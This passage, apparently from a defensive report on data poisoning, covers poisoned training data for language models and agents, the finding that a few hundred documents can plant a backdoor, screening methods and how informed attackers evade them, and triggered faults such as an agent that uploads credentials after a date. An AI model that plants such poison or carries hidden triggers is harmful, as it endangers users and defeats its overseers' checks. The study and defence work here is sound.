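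The lower dose was one million of 100 billion tokens. It took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The team estimated that poisoning the same share of the two trillion tokens used to train Meta's largest Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. NYU Langone's summary suggests that the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the passage that Kowatek quotes mentions Llama 2 only in a cost estimate. No outsider could have retrained GPT-4, since OpenAI has never released its weights.

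The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, probably in large part because of how such tests work. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern vaccines, and the poison makes the model miss one more of the 20. Its score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. Many medical benchmarks also have the model choose an answer from a list, whereas the harm in this study appeared in text that the models wrote. To find such a fault, a developer needs open-ended questions on each subject and a clean model's answers for comparison.

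The team's own defence flags harmful content by comparing the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The defence doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, and it runs on consumer hardware. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content that the poisoned models produced.

The check also raised false alarms. Artsi and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct. Since the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, about 80% of its flags were correct, although they print 81.3%. That share would be lower in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. For example, if half of the test material was harmful, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless half. At the same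 rate of false alarms, about three in four flags would be false if only 7% of answers were harmful.

A company could build something similar for the file agent by comparing each command with its documentation. This would catch an option that does not exist or does the opposite of what the agent intends, but not a correct command run in the wrong folder.

### Decline without an attacker

A model can also get worse because its developer trained it on poor material that nobody planted. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* with posts from Twitter, now X. They continued the pretraining of four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the posts, then fine-tuned each on 5,000 general instructions.

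They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while the control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini labelled sensational or superficial posts as junk. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time. In each comparison, the junk and control sets had about the same number of tokens, which was only about 1.2 million for the first definition.

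The table shows how Llama 3 8B Instruct scored after training on mixtures of short, popular posts and control posts. In the first test, the model answers school science questions with written reasoning, and in the second, it finds and combines information in long texts. The last column is a risk score for responses to harmful requests, where lower is safer.

| Added training data | Science questions | Long texts | Risk score |
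|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| No junk, all control posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

At 20% junk, the scores barely differed from those for control posts alone. At 100%, the model lost almost 15 points on science questions and almost 19 on long texts compared with the control. The worst result was on a long-text task that required following variables through a passage, where the score fell from 86.3 to 22.4. The second definition of junk had a weaker effect. Science scores stayed between 76.6 and 77.6 until the data were entirely junk, then fell to 67.7.

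Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort the wrong science answers by type. The most common problem was an answer with no reasoning, which occurred in 84% of the junk-trained model's failures. But it occurred in more than 70% of failures in every condition, so junk training made an existing weakness more frequent. They did not test agents. A file agent that developed the same habit might delete a folder without first listing its contents, and the damage would appear mainly in tasks with many steps.

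The decline was hard to repair. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged Llama model on up to 50,000 instructions, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Further pretraining on ordinary web text helped less. The best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. Asking the model to criticise and correct its own answers raised its error rate. Six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini reduced the skipping of reasoning steps to about its original level, but the stronger model was doing part of the work.

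These numbers may not generalise. Xing and colleagues call the work a pilot study and limit their findings to these models and this platform. Their main comparison averages over only four models. The first definition also mixes popularity with length, and training on fragments of fewer than 30 tokens could make a model worse at long texts. When they separated the two, length alone lowered scores on science questions by 10.0 points and popularity alone lowered them by 16.6, so length cannot explain the whole decline. The model never saw how many likes a post had, so popularity seems more likely to be a sign of some quality in the writing than a cause.

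The doses were also unrealistic. A developer who adds social media posts normally mixes them with much other data, and the results in the 20% row give little reason to worry about a small amount of junk. The experiment is better evidence that a broad, lasting decline does not imply an attacker.

### Campaigns to feed false data to crawlers

Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers, began in January 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the service asks website owners to hide links to its material in their pages. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that members of the project work for major US AI companies.

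The aim is general damage, without a trigger or a particular victim. Zhang and colleagues collected 968 text responses and 1,003 code responses from the service, and found that most of the text imitated technical documentation. The model behind a file agent learns its commands from this kind of material, so a successful campaign might affect technical work more than general conversation.

Poison Fountain is part of a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the web with misleading text, and artists who use Nightshade to alter their images so that models learn the wrong things. Some supporters argue that unreliable models would discourage companies from taking creative work without permission. The article notes that large developers filter and review their data, and that systems for hospitals or banks may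 be easier targets because they learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The file agent may be an easier target for the same reasons, since it learns from a few thousand traces.

A Reddit group for poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post invented stories in the hope that models will repeat them. One favourite was that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, the AI search feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users the false answer that Vance had infected President Trump and that both men were dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames this partly on the campaign and partly on the feature's poor handling of several sources.

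When someone asks a question, a search feature fetches pages and passes their text to the model. False posts can therefore change the answer without changing any weights, and the error can disappear once the search returns other pages. The case supports a narrower claim than Dellinger's suggestion that the group got misinformation into AI models.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google's Gemini app was repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, training can hardly explain this, because developers do not gather new data, train a model and release it within a day.

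Neither case is evidence of damage to a released model, and the tool-generated documents that Zhang and colleagues found in public crawls show only that such material can reach training data. To show an effect on a released model, someone would have to find a fault that persists with search turned off and link it to that material in the training data. None of these accounts reports such a finding, but that is weak reassurance, because a small decline would be hard to notice and the largest developers do not publish their training data.

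### Separating an attack from ordinary decline

Suppose version 3 of the file agent completed 90% of the company's test tasks and version 4 completes 86%. Before suspecting the training data, the company should run both versions on the same saved folders, with the same software and no access to the web. If version 3 now also scores 86%, the tasks or the surrounding software have changed. If version 4 now scores 90%, the problem is something it reads while running, as in the DuckDuckGo case. If the gap remains, the cause is probably in the weights.

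#### A comparison run on trusted data

The company can then train another copy of version 4, replacing only the suspect data with the same amount of data whose origin it knows. The starting weights, number of updates and later fine-tuning stay the same. If $S$ is the score on a test, the fall from the old version to the new one has two parts:

$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = (S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{trusted}}) + (S_{\text{trusted}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

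The first bracket is the change that would have happened with trusted data too, and the second is the effect of using the suspect data instead. In the experiment with short, popular posts, Llama's science score fell by 20.0 points, of which 5.1 belong in the first bracket and 14.9 in the second.

Without the comparison run, a developer could wrongly blame the sensational posts for the rise in the model's risk score. The score rose from 61.4 to 84.4 when Xing and colleagues trained the model on those posts, but it also rose to 83.8 with the control posts. All but 0.6 points of the 23.0-point increase therefore occurred without any junk.

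The comparison can show that the suspect data caused the fall, but not that anyone intended it. The low-quality posts produced a clear difference with no attacker involved. A comparison can also miss an attack if both copies start from a downloaded model that is already contaminated, because the fault lowers both scores and largely cancels out. The company could repeat its own fine-tuning on a different base model, but it could not repeat several trillion tokens of pretraining.

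Chance can also produce a gap between two runs. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models gave very different results when only the random seed changed. The company should therefore train several copies of each kind of model and check whether the gap between the kinds is larger than the variation within each.

#### A fall where one source dominates

The company can also break down its test results by subject and compare them with how much training data each supplier provided on that subject. Suppose the whole four-point fall comes from tasks involving compressed archives. These make up 8% of the test tasks, and success on them has dropped from 90% to 40%. If one vendor supplied 300 of the 340 training traces that deal with archives, that vendor's traces are the obvious place to look.

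The vendor may still be innocent. It might have recorded the traces with an old version of the archiving program, whose commands no longer work. The new test tasks might also include a type of archive that none of the traces covers. Removing the 300 traces and retraining would not show whether they caused the failures, because the agent would have only 40 examples left and might fail for that reason alone. The company needs to replace them with a similar number from another source.

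A broad drop in quality can still come from a narrow source. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, the score that fell most was for following variables through a long text, which had nothing to do with the posts. Kowatek reports that in Alber and colleagues' larger attacks, the models also became less reliable on medical topics that the false articles did not cover. A bad habit such as skipping steps could likewise spread from one vendor's archive traces to everything the file agent does.

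#### A date that matches a data change

If the company first used the vendor's traces in version 4, the timing of the drop in quality is consistent with poisoning. But a new version usually brings other changes, such as a different base model or new instructions. The company can separate the effects of these changes by keeping the weights from intermediate stages of training and testing each set. A drop that begins when the new traces enter training is stronger evidence of poisoning than one that appears in the same release.

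Dates are more useful for ruling out a cause than for confirming one. A model whose data collection ended in 2025 cannot have learned from Poison Fountain, which did not exist yet. But a page can stay in a crawl archive for years before a developer trains on it, so quality may start to fall long after the attacker published the page. The relevant date is when the developer added that part of the archive to the training data.

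An attacker can also hide poisoning behind a change that the developer expects. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these systems on recent readings because the equipment's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates the signals of faulty sensors during the retraining period can teach the detector to ignore a later attack. The poison arrives in a routine update, and any change in the detector looks like an adjustment to the drift. A data-ordering attack changes only the order in which the model sees its training data, so investigators would find no change in the data itself to match with the loss of quality.

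For the file agent, all three signs might point to the vendor's 300 traces. That would be enough reason to stop training on them, whether somebody planted the errors or a badly written script produced them. To find out which, the company would have to read the traces and ask the vendor how it recorded them.

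## Screening training data, and how little poison is enough

By the time the company links an agent's failures to a vendor's 300 traces, it has already paid to train on them. Screening looks for bad examples before training starts. No filter finds all of them, so the company needs to know how many can get through without damaging the agent.

### Where the figure of 250 documents comes from

The widely quoted figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

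The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, which is easy to measure during pretraining, before the model can follow instructions. The measure was perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

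The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

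It also held in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted this curve to the results:

$$S(k, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here $S$ is the attack success rate, $k$ the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset. For $S$ to stay the same as $n$ grows, $0.86^k \ln n$ has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 therefore requires

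$$\Delta k = \frac{\ln(\ln 100{,}000 / \ln 1{,}000)}{-\ln 0.86} = \frac{\ln(5/3)}{0.151} \approx 3.4$$

more poisoned examples. In other words, a hundred times as much data costs the attacker three or four extra examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so the curve is a summary of their measurements and a poor guide to much larger datasets.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages took 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate (the size of each update), but only 20 at a rate sixteen times higher.

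Later training can largely undo the attack. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the 6.9-billion-parameter model's rate almost to zero. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the fault is can't write them.

### Whether the number or the share matters

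Other experiments seem to show that the poison rate does matter. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on poisoned preference data (pairs of better and worse answers). In one attack, the preferred answers were edited so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen company, politician or political topic. When 3% of the examples were poisoned, the attack raised the frequency of these mentions by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over four targets.

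They then varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% on three models and fitted

$$\ln f = a r + b$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the mention, $r$ is the poison rate as a fraction, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and target. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own equation doesn't support this. For Llama 3 8B and the carmaker Tesla, $a$ is 143.37 and $b$ is −7.41, which gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Almost all of the effect comes at the top of the range.

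The fit is also unreliable for some targets. For the same model and a politician's name, it predicts a frequency above 100% before the poison rate reaches 3%. The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the amount of poison. Across eight triggers, the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B with Tesla as the target ranged from about 5% to 97%.

These results do not contradict the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough. Fu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together, and the curve does not show which one mattered. The same is largely true of Hu and colleagues' pretraining runs, where the harmful command almost disappeared in most tests when fewer documents were poisoned.

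Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data separately, and found that the share mattered. They fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion. With the share held at 40%, a set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

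The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the hidden liking in this test had no trigger. When a backdoor has a trigger, the clean examples do not contain it, so they teach the model little about how to respond when it appears. In this test, every clean example trained the model on the same kind of input as the poison and pulled it back towards normal answers. The strength of each example probably matters too, because a page of gibberish is a much stronger training signal than a faint preference in a one-line answer. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

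Another difference is that Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining attacks before any further training, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A working harmful command is also a more specific output than gibberish. The figure of 250 documents is good evidence that a simple triggered fault needs very little poison, but fewer documents may still do harm, and an attack that uses 250 may still fail.

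The closest evidence for the file agent's fine-tuning data is Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test, in which 80 poisoned traces among about 4,000 had almost no effect, but 100 nearly always worked. A larger model may not raise the number of poisoned traces needed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. Fu and colleagues found that the effect of model size varied by family, with larger Qwen2.5 models more vulnerable and larger Yi-1.5 models less so.

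### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It catches about 248 of the 250 and also flags about 100,000 clean documents. The share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 250}{0.99 \times 250 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}750} \approx \frac{1}{405}$$

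Two or three poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. Checking the flagged documents by hand would be impractical, since at one minute each it would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Discarding them all would be easier and would remove only 1% of the data, but it could still harm the model if most of the false alarms are on one subject, such as pages that explain how to delete files.

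If 100 of 5,000 fine-tuning traces are poisoned, however, the same filter flags 99 of them and 49 clean ones. About two-thirds of the flagged traces are poisoned, and a reviewer can read all 148 in a few days.

An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more poison. If he plants $N$ examples and the attack fails with $k$ or fewer, the filter has to catch a share of at least

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

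If $k$ is 100, a filter needs to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents but 99.6% of 25,000. The filter that catches 99% would leave 250 of the 25,000 in the data, though it would still make the attacker do a hundred times as much work. By Graf and colleagues' figures, a commenter would have to post on about 19 million random pages instead of 190,000.

A single detection rate also doesn't show which attacks a filter misses. An attacker usually makes all the poisoned examples in an attack the same way, so a filter that catches 99% of poison on average may catch every example from one attack and none from another. The company therefore needs to know how each screening method works and which attacks get past it.

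### Removing outliers

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes defences that remove examples before training from those that act during or after it, which need white-box access to the model. Screening belongs to the first group, although several screening methods train a temporary model on the suspect data and inspect its internals. Most tests have used images or chatbot answers. Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive research on agents concentrates on malicious instructions in what an agent reads, with less attention to poisoning.

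Outlier removal assumes that poisoned examples are rare and differ from the rest in some common way. In a method called spectral signatures, the developer trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal activity for each example as a list of numbers, $h_i$. He computes the average $\mu$ of these lists and the direction $v$ in which they vary most, then gives each example the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu) \cdot v\big)^2$$

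and removes the examples with the highest scores. If the poison has pushed a group of examples in the same direction, they end up at the top of the ranking. The developer has to decide how many to remove, and the right number depends on the poison rate, which he doesn't know.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this method against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method caught between 80% and 99.8% of the poisoned images in four of the attacks and less than 1% in the other three. One of those three changed only 0.05% of the images, left their labels correct and used a trigger that closely resembled ordinary features of the target class.

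An attacker who knows the filtering method can choose poison that falls inside the normal range. In the earlier formula for calculated poison, this means restricting the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$ to examples that pass the filter. As Draganov and colleagues note, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2022 that an attacker could beat data-sanitisation defences on simple classification tasks. A filter that works against attacks designed without knowledge of it may therefore do much worse once its details are public.

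### Detectors built on a trusted sample

Instead of searching for unusual examples, a developer can compare the suspect data with a small sample that he knows is clean. Pan and colleagues do this with ASSET, which trains a detector to respond differently to clean and poisoned examples. The detector gives each image a score for every possible label, and its loss is the variance of those scores. Training alternates between two steps. The first lowers the loss on trusted images, and the second raises it on the suspect data. Together they aim for

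$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \frac{1}{|D_b|} \sum_{x \in D_b} L(x; \theta) - \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} L(x; \theta) \right]$$

where $D_b$ is the trusted sample, $D$ the suspect dataset, $\theta$ the detector's weights and $L$ the loss. The clean images in $D$ resemble those in $D_b$, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Nothing in the trusted sample resembles the poison, so its loss goes up.

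This basic version fails when poison is rare, because the second step mostly processes clean images. Pan and colleagues added a smaller network that first picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, using features from a model trained on the poisoned data. The second step then raises the loss only on those images. To set the cut-off, ASSET ignores the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the remaining losses and flags any image whose loss is very unlikely under that curve. This method doesn't require an estimate of the poison rate, but it assumes that at least half of the data are clean.

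With 1,000 trusted images, ASSET caught 95.8% of the poison on average across the seven attacks and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean images. In the worst case, it caught 90.7% and wrongly flagged 8.1%. The next-best method was confusion training, which mixes in trusted images with random labels so that a model has difficulty learning anything except the planted pattern. It caught 83.5% of the poison on average, but none in one attack.

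The next table shows how many poisoned images each method left in a set of 50,000 when the trigger was a small visible patch. Pan and colleagues found that more than 30 leftover images could still produce an attack success rate above 30%.

| Poisoned images | Left by spectral signatures | Left by confusion training | Left by ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 37 | 0 | 17 |
| 2,500 | 109 | 20 | 13 |
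| 10,000 | 817 | 16 | 7 |
| 25,000 | 7,963 | 25,000 | 4 |

The older methods were also unreliable when Pan and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, which is how the company builds the file agent. A pretrained model's internal activity separates clean and poisoned images less clearly. None of the seven competing methods detected more than 70.4% of the poisoned images on average, while ASSET detected 97.2%.

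#### When the attacker knows the detector

Pan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method, the network designs, the poisoned dataset and the trusted sample. The attacker trained a copy of the detector and slightly changed each poisoned image to lower its loss. The table compares detection, and attack success after filtering, for the three attacks that hid best and one that gained little.

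| Attack | Poison caught, attacker unaware | Poison caught, attacker fully informed | Attack success after filtering, fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 99.5% | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct labels, simple trigger (Label Consistent) | 96.2% | 41.4% | 20.3% |
| Correct labels, optimised trigger (Narcissus) | 92.0% | 36.0% | 5.5% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 100% | 98.1% | 8.4% |

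Hiding the poison also made it weaker. Even without a filter, the third attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 25.3% when the attacker disguised the poison. Pan and colleagues reduced every attack's success rate to below 4% by training the finished model to unlearn the flagged images. But when the attacker disguised the Label Consistent poison, the detector wrongly flagged 37.3% of clean images, and unlearning them cut the model's accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%.

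An attacker who did not know the network designs did much worse. ASSET caught at least 83.4% of his poison, although in one case it also flagged almost half of the clean images. A company that uses such a detector should therefore keep the detector's design and trusted sample secret from anyone who supplies data. The fully informed attacker in this test adjusted his images against a detector he had already trained, but the defender then trained a new one. An attacker who planned for that retraining might do better.

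The trusted sample was also close to ideal, since Pan and colleagues took it from the dataset's own test images. The file agent has no comparable set of clean data. The company could record 1,000 traces on isolated machines, using folders its own staff created, but these would lack many of the unusual files that customers send. Ordinary traces with those files might look poisoned as a result. A similar mismatch caused the false alarms when Boisvert and colleagues tried to detect backdoors from a model's weights.

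### Review by a language model

A developer can also have a language model read the training data. In the simplest version, the model gets a list of things to look for and decides whether to keep each example. Without such a list, the model can first read a sample, list suspicious themes, and then remove the examples that match them. Draganov and colleagues used the second method with 1,000 sampled examples. On a known backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, it caught every poisoned example and wrongly flagged 6% of the others.

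The reviewer flagged at most 1.2% of the examples that carried a hidden preference. Telling it the target, the method and what to look for raised this only to between 1.4% and 5.8%. GPT-4.1 mini was then fine-tuned on the filtered data to test whether the remaining poison still worked, and was asked 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the attacker's target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

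| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Reviewer with no information | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Reviewer told about the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

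Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences, including random removal, and found none that consistently stopped the attack. Rewriting reduced the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is a larger gain than their description of "marginal" suggests. It did not help with the United Kingdom, but each percentage is based on only 50 questions, so small differences may be chance.

Filtering was especially hard in these runs because every example in the dataset was poisoned. An outlier method had no clean majority to compare the poison with, and a filter would have had to discard nearly everything. This setup is closer to a vendor who controls a whole dataset than to a stranger who slips in 250 documents. But some of the poison also survived in a backdoored version of the attack, in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. Neither the informed reviewer nor rewriting removed that backdoor.

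The attackers had also screened their examples with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model that later served as the reviewer. Its low detection rate is therefore best read as the result of an attack on a reviewer the attacker knows. Anyone who can query the company's reviewing model can screen examples this way. The company can make this harder by using several different models and not revealing which ones.

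It is unclear how well the result applies to agents, because Draganov and colleagues planted a preference in conversation and did not test harmful actions. When the file agent empties a backup folder, the trace contains a command that a reviewer can see and judge, but the guard models in Boisvert and colleagues' tests missed most such steps. Asking the reviewer a narrower question might work better, such as whether the user's request required each deletion. The company would have to test this on traces with planted faults, including some that contain instructions telling the reviewer to approve them. Rewriting is less useful for agent traces because a reworded command may do something else or nothing.

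### Influence estimates

The methods so far judge an example by what it looks like or how a model responds to it. An influence estimate instead asks how much the example contributed to a particular behaviour. The direct way to find out would be to remove the example, train the model again and see what changed. With thousands of traces, this would mean thousands of training runs, so researchers approximate the answer from gradients:

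$$I(z, b) \approx \frac{1}{N} \, \nabla L(b)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $b$ is an example of the faulty behaviour, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss at the trained weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. A large positive value means that removing $z$ would make the model worse at producing $b$, so $z$ probably helped teach the fault.

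The company could take a run in which the file agent emptied the backup folder, compute $I$ for each of its 5,000 fine-tuning traces, and read the 50 with the highest values. This requires the model's weights and a gradient for every trace. For a model with billions of weights, nobody can compute $H$ exactly, so the company would need to estimate it. The company also has to know what the fault looks like, so before the first failure it could only try faults it fears, such as deletions or messages to outside addresses.

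An attacker who knows the company uses influence estimates can spread the poison over many examples, each with a small effect. Gradient matching already works this way, because only the sum of the poisoned examples' gradients has to match the attacker's goal. The company would then have to look for groups of traces that push the model in the same direction.

*TraceGuard* (2026) applies a related idea to datasets of images with captions. Poisoned examples have to influence training together, and the method looks for the traces this leaves in the relationships between images and text. It combines several rankings and decides how much to remove without knowing the poison rate. In tests on 19 attack configurations, it suppressed a range of attacks and kept substantially more clean data than some competing defences. Its stated limits are attackers who adapt to it, dependence on the model that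 encodes the images and text, and false alarms on datasets with no poison. False alarms matter because most datasets a company screens will probably be clean.

### Provenance controls

A company can also record where its data came from and who has changed it. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with checks on the whole dataset and tests of the finished model, because filtering alone failed in their experiments.

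Suppose a vendor sends the company a file of its 1,000 traces. The vendor hashes the file and signs the hash with its private key. The company verifies the signature with the matching public key and checks that the file matches the hash. An engineer proposes adding the file to the training data, and a second person has to approve the change. The company records both names, the time and the hash in an append-only log, where no one can edit or delete old entries. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would break every later link.

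| Control | What it reveals or prevents | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A change to the file after someone computed the hash | Poison that was already in the file |
| Digital signature | A file from someone who does not have the vendor's key | Poison that the vendor added or failed to notice, or a file signed with a stolen key |
| Append-only log | An attempt to hide an earlier change | A false entry that someone wrote at the time |
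| Approval by two people | A change that one insider makes alone | Two insiders working together, or a second person who approves without looking |

These controls don't depend on what the poison looks like, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising it. They work best against people who tamper with data after the company receives it, such as an engineer who edits a few traces the night before training. They can do little about a contaminated source. If a customer's file contains planted text and the teacher agent follows it, the company will hash, sign and log a genuine recording of a harmful run, and two honest people may approve it.

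To make the records useful in that case, the company has to attach them to individual traces instead of whole datasets. Each trace should list the files and web pages that the teacher opened, with their hashes and sources. If a filter or reviewer later finds a bad trace, the company can pull every other trace that used the same customer's files, including those that passed the filter.

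## Testing a finished agent for hidden faults

A poisoned trace that passes every filter and carries a valid signature still ends up in the training data. The company therefore has to test the finished file agent too, without knowing whether it has a fault or what would trigger it.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss triggered faults

A benchmark scores an agent on a fixed set of tasks. A backdoor does not affect the score unless one of the tasks happens to contain the trigger, which is why the poisoned agents of Wang and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues did about as well as clean ones.

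In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials when their instructions gave the year as 2026. They fine-tuned open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversations about command-line work, half of which were poisoned with an extra tool call that performed the upload. They then tested the models on 1,000 new requests, each run once with the year set to 2026 and once with an earlier year. The poisoned agents made the extra call in at least 99.6% of the 2026 runs and at most 0.6% of the earlier-year runs. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged between 0.1 points below the original model and 0.6 points above it. A company that tested such an agent in 2025 and relied on its benchmark scores would have put it into use before the fault appeared in 2026.

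### How many runs it takes to meet a trigger

If a share $p$ of test runs contains the trigger and the runs are independent, the chance that none of $n$ runs contains it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the company needs

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a trigger appears in one run in 10,000, this gives $2.9957 / 0.000100005$, or about 30,000 runs. If it appears in 5% of runs, this gives $2.9957 / 0.0513 = 58.4$, so 59 runs are enough.

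If the agent responds to the trigger in only a share $s$ of triggered runs, $p \times s$ replaces $p$ in the formula. The last column of the table assumes that $s$ is one half, roughly the rate at which Hu and colleagues' largest model responded to the file path.

| Share of runs with the trigger | Runs needed if the fault always appears | Runs needed if it appears half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
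| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The runs also have to differ from one another. A company that runs each of its 300 test tasks 100 times has 30,000 runs but only 300 chances of including the trigger. If each task has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one does is about 3%.

In these formulas, $p$ is the share of test runs with the trigger, which can be very different from the share in later use. For the date trigger in *SilentCall*, $p$ is 0 in tests with an earlier date and 1 in runs after the trigger date. A rare string that only the attacker types may never occur in the company's tests, in which case $p$ is 0 and no number of runs is enough to find the fault. If 30,000 runs show no fault, that is good evidence that the fault appears in fewer than one in 10,000 runs of the kind the company tested, but it is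 not evidence about other kinds of runs.

### How many runs it takes to see a general decline

A fault without a trigger is present in every run, but the company has to distinguish it from chance. Suppose a clean agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the suspect one in 87%. The number of runs needed for each of the two agents is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

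where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good agents would appear to differ in one comparison out of twenty. The value $z_\beta = 0.84$ sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the decline if it is real. With these numbers,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0900 + 0.1131)}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}771$$

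or about 1,800 runs per agent. A fall to 80% would take only about 200 runs per agent, but a fall to 89% would take about 14,700.

Half of these runs are for the clean agent, which could be the previous version or a copy trained on trusted data.

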